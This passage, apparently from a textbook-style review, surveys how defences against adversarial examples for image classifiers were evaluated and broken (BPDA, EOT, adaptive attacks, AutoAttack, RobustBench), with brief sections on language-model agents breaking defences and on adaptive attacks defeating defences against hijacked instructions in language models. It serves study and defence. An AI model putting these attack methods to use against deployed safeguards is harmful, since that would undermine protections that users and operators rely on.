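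The classifier's measured robust accuracy is now almost equal to its clean accuracy, but the defence has not removed any of the adversarial examples. Shifting every value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight still lowers the score by 0.96, because rounding does not change a shift of eight whole levels.

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, which excludes networks that learn to mask gradients in training. The paper describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way to evaluate defences that show each kind.

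### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, because the defence contains a step like rounding or because of numerical errors. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The evaluator runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it and return almost the same image, so the identity function, whose slope is 1, is often close enough. In the rounding example, BPDA recovers the classifier's weights exactly, and one FGSM step finds the worst case.

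BPDA should use its differentiable approximation only on the backward pass. An evaluator who also uses it on the forward pass is attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. Because BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, it usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

They tested it on thermometer encoding, a defence meant to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The defence replaces each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x > k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry is a step function, so it has no useful slope. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used the ramp

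min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which rises with slope 1 once x passes k/l. At 0.66, the first six ramps have slope 1 and the other four have slope 0. (They describe the encoding as this ramp rounded down, but that would give almost nothing but zeros. It is the ramp rounded up.)

The defence's developers tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack of their own design and reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, they reported 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. PGD training without the encoding gives close to 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the developers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

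### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image. Every gradient computation then gives a different answer, and a step that works for one set of random choices may fail for the next. The remedy is to average. If t is a random transformation of the image, the attacker wants a change that works on average over t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

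∇ E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[∇ f(t(x))].

The evaluator therefore draws several random transformations at each step and averages their gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one component of the true gradient is 1 and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging 25 gradients reduces the chance that this component has the wrong sign from 37% to 5%.

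One ImageNet defence enlarged each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros at a random position to 331 pixels, giving 12,528 combinations. Its developers attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy on the images the classifier had originally got right, and described an attack on many more as computationally impossible. But an attacker only needs to sample afresh at each step, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. EOT cut accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

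Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switched off units in every layer. Its developers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. They first had to fix a numerical problem that arose because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero.

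### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may run the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for each round. If each of 100 rounds shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 1/38,000 of it remains, and if each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly 14,000-fold.

In this case, the evaluator can use a change of variables. Suppose the defence first applies a long procedure g that moves the image onto some set of "natural" images. The evaluator looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and searches over z instead of over the image. The evaluator can then compute the gradient without differentiating through g.

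Defense-GAN, which its developers tested on MNIST, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network G can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over G's inputs and found images G(z) that were close to a real digit but misclassified. A perfect search for the nearest image would return these unchanged, and the defence's accuracy would be 0%. Defense-GAN's actual search, by gradient descent, is imperfect and altered the adversarial images enough that they were no longer misclassified. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. Some of Defense-GAN's resistance therefore comes from errors in its search, which a better attack might get around.

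### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives each defence's accuracy without added adversarial training, except for the last two rows, where adversarial training is the defence.

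| Defence | Data | Obfuscated gradient | Accuracy in the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG compression, image quilting and others) | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
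| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. Local intrinsic dimensionality is on the list although it is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers said they had not meant it as a defence. It missed adversarial examples that made the undefended classifier very confident in the wrong answer, so no special attack was needed to defeat it.

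The defences in the last two rows were as robust as claimed, but the claims differed greatly. Cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples from a previously trained network to the training set, kept 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, whereas PGD training keeps over 70%. The table's 47% for PGD training is for a budget of 0.031 and agrees with the figures Mądry and colleagues published. They had also checked their networks for the symptoms of obfuscated gradients before publishing.

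The nine were all the defences of their kind at the conference, so a selection of weak papers cannot explain the result. Athalye and colleagues examined only one year at one conference, though, and left out the two defences with proofs.

### Warning signs

Masking often leaves traces in a defence's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack has more chances, so if it loses, it has probably got stuck.
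2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, and should never do worse.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed on fewer than 100% of images. With no limit, the attacker can replace a cat with a dog.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples in a ball where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more.
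5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. The larger ball contains the smaller one, and with it every adversarial example inside.

The published results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples generated on another network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Each sign is good evidence that an attack is failing, but an evaluation without any of them can still be wrong. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights, and the strength of the noise is learned during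 training. Its developers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked the network with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, more than six points below the network without it. They recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checklist, but acknowledge that the longer checklist will still miss some cases.

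*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six automatic tests for failures in the attack itself. One flags a gradient of zero. Another adds 100 tiny random changes to an image and flags a loss that varies by more than 10% on average. A third flags an attack whose loss was still falling noticeably in its last ten steps. The tests also exposed a bug in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries, which returned the last image of the search even when that image did not fool the model and an earlier one had. This bug could have inflated the robust accuracy reported for any model tested with these libraries, with or without a defence. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that no others exist. A certificate is still needed to rule out adversarial examples that every attack has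 missed.

Gradient masking can still arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary two-class models for reading ballots. The models were so confident that their outputs were exactly 0 and 1 in floating-point arithmetic, much as in defensive distillation, and a modified loss solved the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them. When random noise replaced the defence's gradient, the attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had given the attacker almost no useful information.

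*Auto-ART* (2026), a review, lists two further cases. Defences that clean images with diffusion models, a type of image generator, often pass incorrect gradients back to the attack. Certain settings of TRADES also appear to mask gradients, which makes the trained networks look more robust than they are. The review finds that no single procedure yet covers every setting in which masking occurs. Papers still cite the absence of a warning sign as evidence against masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) rejects masking as the explanation for its results on an object detector, partly because transferred attacks did worse than white-box ones. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

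### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues called for such attacks in every evaluation. They also recommended running several attacks and counting the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, the defence's accuracy is 50% against either attack alone and 0% against an attacker who tries both.

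Researchers took up the first recommendation quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. Ten of the 13 papers had included some form of adaptive evaluation. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, each at the budget the defence's developers chose.

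| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier tests | Accuracy in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with rejection of suspicious inputs | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, without rejection | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |

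Some earlier attacks were suitable but stopped too soon. This happened with the diverse ensemble, which did not mask gradients. Its developers had tried many attacks, but these were all similar and took only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack found adversarial examples for the remaining images.

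Other evaluations maximised the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not always consistent, as in the earlier example where the change with the higher loss did not fool the model. One of the 13 defences trained the network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class, and classified new images by the nearest point. Attacks on the softmax cross-entropy had little success against it, but directly attacking the distance to the target points reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

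Two years after EOT had become known in this field, some evaluations of randomised defences still handled the randomness incorrectly. Mixup inference blends the input with other images at random and averages the predictions. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack that averaged several finished adversarial examples, when it should have averaged the gradients at each step. ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs them. Its developers used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the random choice of dropped pixels. An attack that did both reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 15%.

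k-winners-take-all sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so the network's output jumps whenever the set of winners changes. The defence has no randomness, but Tramèr and colleagues treated the jumps like random noise. They estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image and followed it for 100 steps.

Developers of defences that detect adversarial examples built complicated attacks to test them. One detector rejects an image if adding noise changes its class, or if its nearest adversarial example is too far away. Its developers attacked it using a loss with four weighted terms, two of which were not differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then used binary search between it and the original image to find a point near the decision boundary. That point passes both tests,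 and the attack reduced accuracy to below 1%. Against another detector, which compares the logits with and without noise, they altered the input until its logits matched those of a clean image from a different class. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged over the noise.

Several of these defences seemed to improve on adversarial training when combined with it. Under better attacks, k-winners-take-all, ME-Net and asymmetrical training without rejection were all less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had earlier failed in the same way and for the same reason.

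The teams behind 12 of the 13 defences replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues had picked defences that illustrated different ideas before attacking any of them, so the sample isn't random, but it isn't biased towards easy targets either. Tramèr and colleagues do not say that the underlying ideas are worthless. ME-Net's remaining 15% accuracy did not fall further even when they removed its preprocessing, so the network itself had apparently become somewhat robust. Mixup inference ended 1.4 points above its adversarially trained baseline.

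Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques that were already well known. The defences' developers lacked a good hypothesis about where their own defence was weak, and many reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that reusing attacks can't work in general, because for any given attack somebody can build a fragile defence that stops it. For the same reason, they doubt that a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can replace adaptive ones. Four defences were tested with both AutoAttack and their adaptive attacks, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that the adaptive attacks broke completely.

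The same thing later happened to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to fully or substantially break twelve well-known defences against harmful or hijacked instructions.

### A defence undone by one line of code

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference, accepted a paper on SABRE, a defence that filters noise out of an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its developers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, succeeded on only 11% of images. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke the defence by changing one line of the evaluation code.

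SABRE's published results contained impossible numbers. The blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) points to an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every digit the same grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right. On a dataset of spoken commands, SABRE's accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD, which means the attack was weaker than leaving the recordings unchanged.

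SABRE appeared robust because its evaluation misused BPDA. The defence's filter was differentiable and had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a much worse approximation. After Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it fell to under 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with 100.

The developers accepted this result and released a changed version, which Carlini also broke. This happened three times. The table shows what made the attack fail each time and the single change that fixed the attack.

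| Version | What misled the attack | Change to the code | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA around a filter that did not need it | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step whose slope had the wrong sign | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | A rounding step with a slope of zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Unknown | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

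The rounding step in the second version was supposed to be differentiable, but between jumps it returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input. Its slope was therefore slightly negative almost everywhere, even though the function rises overall, and gradient attacks moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini calls this the most extreme gradient masking he has seen. In the fourth version, the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the direction of its steps. He does not know why the gradients pointed the wrong way, and the developers had not checked the adversarial examples he sent them.

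In their reply, the developers said that by "adaptive attack" they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed for SABRE to future work. They also considered attacks without gradients to be outside their threat model. Carlini's answer, that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, seems decisive. The developers accepted that the limit on accuracy at 0.5 was sound in theory but said that a given attack might not find the grey image. That is true, but it means the accuracy they reported reflected the attack's failure to find that image rather than the strength of the defence.

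SABRE's faults were mostly programming errors, so we can learn little from them about whether its filter is a good idea, and more about peer review. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist from the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and pictures from the SABRE paper, it identified both impossible results. The conference had also accepted a flawed defence the year before, whose developers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at a budget of 2.5, even though no pixel can change by more than 1. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe robustness to norm-bounded changes as largely unsolved and many evaluations as lacking rigour.

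### Language models as evaluators

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and few people volunteer it for other people's defences. Carlini had broken over 30 published defences by 2024 and was surprised that dozens of others weren't doing the same. A program that could design these attacks would let developers find out before publication whether their defence withstands them.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measure how close language models are to breaking defences on their own. They started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to arXiv over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after hours of work, and ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. They then added 24 cleaned-up versions of known defences from a self-study course.

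For each defence, a language-model agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The agent must return altered versions of the images within this budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. A program can check this without anyone judging the attack itself.

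This rule uses a weaker sense of "broken" than is usual in this literature. The best PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 would not count as broken, since its 45.8% accuracy under attack is just above the 43.65% threshold. A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the defences could be truly robust.

General-purpose coding agents from earlier benchmarks broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works through four steps: run the defence on an image, make the computation differentiable, attack with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. For each step, the table shows the number of real implementations, out of 51, on which each of two models succeeded.

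| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 8 | 13 |
| PGD works | 6 | 11 |

More attacks failed because the models couldn't get the code to run than because gradients were masked. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. Masked gradients did defeat some attempts. In one, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a gradient it had made up, which just returned the sum of the pixel values. The attack ran without errors but failed.

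Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences (75%) in the course exercises. Its reported success rate on real code was 13%, although the table lists six broken defences, or 12%, and a figure caption gives nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on real code, at 21%, but worse on the exercises, at 54%. Since the exercises are rewritten versions of real defences, the gap between exercises and real code probably comes more from the state of the code than from the ideas behind the defences. The two models' reversed ranking also shows that the exercises are a poor guide to which model is better on real code.

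The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

Those scores are for models from 2025, and agents have since done harder work of a similar kind. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested new attack algorithms against language models without human involvement. The resulting algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. The 30% figure very likely underestimates what agents can now do, although finding a better general algorithm is a different task from diagnosing one faulty defence in old research code.

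## Standard attack suites and the progress they record

Adaptive attacks are the best test of a single defence, but they are a poor way to rank many defences, because each result depends on who designed the attack and how much time they spent on it. A ranking needs a procedure that runs the same way on every model. Since 2020 the usual choice has been AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is much higher for recent models than for those from 2017, mostly because recent models are larger and trained on more images. Robust training still lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, but by less than it used to.

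### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many inflated scores on two choices that PGD leaves to the user, the step size and the loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the norm ball, and adds a share of the previous move to each new one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. With ε = 8/255, the steps can shrink from 16 pixel levels to a sixteenth of a level, so the attack first explores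 the ball and then refines the best point.

The suite runs Auto-PGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, which fails on very confident models, as defensive distillation showed. The other is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, and the loss is −200/400, still −0.5. The same change makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is the top of the fraction alone, so it still grows and shrinks with the logits.

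AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The targeted form needs a slightly different denominator because, with the one above, aiming at the third-ranked class would give a constant loss of −1 and so a zero gradient.

The choice of loss matters more than the step size. Across 43 models trained for l_infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.8%. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the logit-ratio loss.

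The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point. It also targets nine wrong classes, because an untargeted version would need a gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

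The four attacks run one after another, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein ran them on 49 published models that make no random choices. The table shows the accuracy each attack left on five of these models: the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, k-winners-take-all, one network by Atzmon and colleagues, and one by Pang and colleagues.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
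|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Each attack failed badly on at least one model. The cross-entropy attack hardly affected the Atzmon and Pang networks, though dividing the Atzmon network's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD work again. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, so its accuracy stayed at the clean value of 79.3%. The full suite reduced accuracy below the developers' reported figures for 48 of the 49 models, by over 10 points for 13 models and over 30 points for eight.

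Scores from PGD alone are not comparable with AutoAttack scores. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method scores 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and Hein proposed the suite as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench made it the basis of a leaderboard, but only for models on which a fixed suite can be expected to work. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

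- The model's gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. This excludes defences that round their inputs, such as thermometer encoding.
- The model must give the same output every time it receives the same image. This excludes random resizing and other randomised defences. Their answer to one image can change between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different for them.
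- The model must not run an optimisation of its own while it classifies. This excludes Defense-GAN.

The organisers argue that most uncertified defences that break these rules only hinder the attack. They concede that randomness can be useful and that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and have promised to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists for models that break them. Entries also need a public paper and, with temporary exceptions, the network's weights, so that the organisers can run the attacks themselves.

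k-winners-take-all satisfies the rules, but its robustness was still overestimated. Repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%, and the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues had already lowered it to 0.16%. RobustBench now flags any model on which Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, a warning sign of gradient masking. It also lists the result of any outside attack that does better than AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model of 2021 had an accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best outside attack. On the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, the results of the best two recorded attacks differed by 0.03 points. Agreement this close suggests that the scores are near the true values, although attacks that miss the same adversarial examples would also agree.

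Some researchers find AutoAttack too strong for their purposes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all ordinarily trained models below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. It also repeats earlier complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. These objections are reasons to doubt that the norm ball is the right test, but they don't make AutoAttack a worse measure of accuracy inside the ball.

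### Testing the attacks themselves

A fixed suite does not show how many adversarial examples it missed. AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences, addresses this by comparing them with each other. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark runs a pool of minimum-norm attacks on a model and records the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. The sizes of these changes give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, called the attack frontier. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches the frontier, and lower the further its curve lies above the frontier.

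Suppose a model classifies two images correctly without an attack, and the smallest known changes that make it misclassify them are 0.2 and 0.4. On the frontier, accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 0.2 and 50% from there to 0.4, so the area under it is 0.3. For an attack that needs changes of 0.3 and 0.4, the area under the curve is 0.35. If both images survived up to 0.4, the area would be 0.4. The frontier is 0.1 below that and the attack is 0.05 below it, so the attack scores 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

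Scionis and colleagues used this score to build suites. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack in the pool raises the score most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the mix of attacks using 17 models and tested it on 13 others, with up to 12,000 queries per image.

At the usual budgets, the new suite lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in l_2 and 0.6 points more in l_1, while AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more in l_infinity. Even the l_2 result barely affects the leaderboard, because none of the 13 models behind that average was trained against l_2 perturbations. The largest drop, from 20.3% to 15.5%, was on an ImageNet network trained for l_infinity. On the four CIFAR-10 networks in the study that were trained for l_2 alone, the two suites agreed to within 0.1 points. The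 new suite contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't rule out errors due to masked gradients.

The choice of norm and budget changes model rankings far more than a better attack does. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l_2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A model by Gowal and colleagues ranked first over the whole range of l_infinity budgets. It kept 66.5% accuracy at an l_infinity budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% under l_1 changes of size 12.

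Standard scores are less settled for attacks that change only a few pixels. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced an l_0 attack and compared it with sparse AutoAttack, the l_0 counterpart of AutoAttack. The new attack was significantly stronger in eight of 18 settings and matched it in nine.

### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

AutoAttack allows comparisons between networks from different years because researchers could also run it on the older ones. The table tracks the leading results on CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES).

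| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES, stopped early | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a diffusion model | – | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Modified network design | 93.3% | 71.1% |
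| 2024 | Larger network, more generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Filter added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, generated images | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Nearly all of these networks use PGD training or TRADES, and the later gains came mostly from changes to the training data. This is consistent with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Gowal and colleagues then combined the extra images with a much larger network.

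Extra photographs are limited, so researchers turned to image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step, and one trained on CIFAR-10 can produce any number of new CIFAR-like images. In 2021, a network trained with a million generated images and no outside photographs reached 64.6%, two points below the best network with outside data. Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% in 2023 with a better generator.

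Comparisons between papers mix the effects of several changes. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of generated images by changing only their share of the training data. They used a mid-sized vision transformer and measured accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which gives somewhat higher figures than AutoAttack.

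| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images added 17 points to both columns, and the real photographs were hardly necessary. The gain is probably smaller for the convolutional networks that earlier researchers used, since these overfit small datasets less than transformers do.

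Size and training time also matter, though less. After 2,000 epochs, the mid-sized transformer scored 71.3% under AutoAttack and a larger one scored 72.2%. Training three times as long raised the mid-sized model's score to 72.5%, and training five times as long raised the larger one's to 75.0%. Wu and colleagues tried their optimiser on a convolutional network and it added only 0.1 points, so the optimiser alone does not explain the result.

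The top score on RobustBench comes from a change made after training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the 73.7% network and measured the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which is the set of activations produced by one filter. Their method replaces every activation close to its channel's mean with the mean itself and leaves the others unchanged. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but can be exploited by an attacker. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

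The filter's gain of 1.6 points is small and less certain than the gains from data. The filter passes no gradient for values near the mean, which is why Amini and colleagues add it only after training. Rounding also blocks gradients, and this hides adversarial examples from attacks that rely on them. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it gives some protection against overestimating robustness, but only an attack designed around the filter could show how much of the gain is real. This doubt does not apply to the transformer's 75.0%.

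ImageNet scores, at the smaller budget of 4/255, have risen even faster. A 2019 network with 63.4% clean accuracy had 27.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported up to 47.6% robust and 73.8% clean accuracy, using weaker image augmentation than the heavy kind normally used. The top RobustBench entry is again a MeanSparse network, a transformer with 62.12% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. Without the MeanSparse filter, its robust accuracy was 59.56%.

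Both records date from 2024. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study of the RobustBench leaderboard, found no newer model on it, so the leaderboard may be missing recent work. It does not include the 2025 transformer, for example.

### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

If more data and larger networks keep helping, how far can they go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks to find out. They varied the number of parameters N from 6 to 316 million, the number of training images D from 5 to 100 million, and the quality of the generated images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images match the statistics of real ones. Their seven generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. One of the formulas they fitted to the loss under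 attack is, with the exponents partly renamed,

L = A/N^a + B(1 + FID)^b / D^c + E(1 + FID)^e.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and images, and low-quality images raise it.

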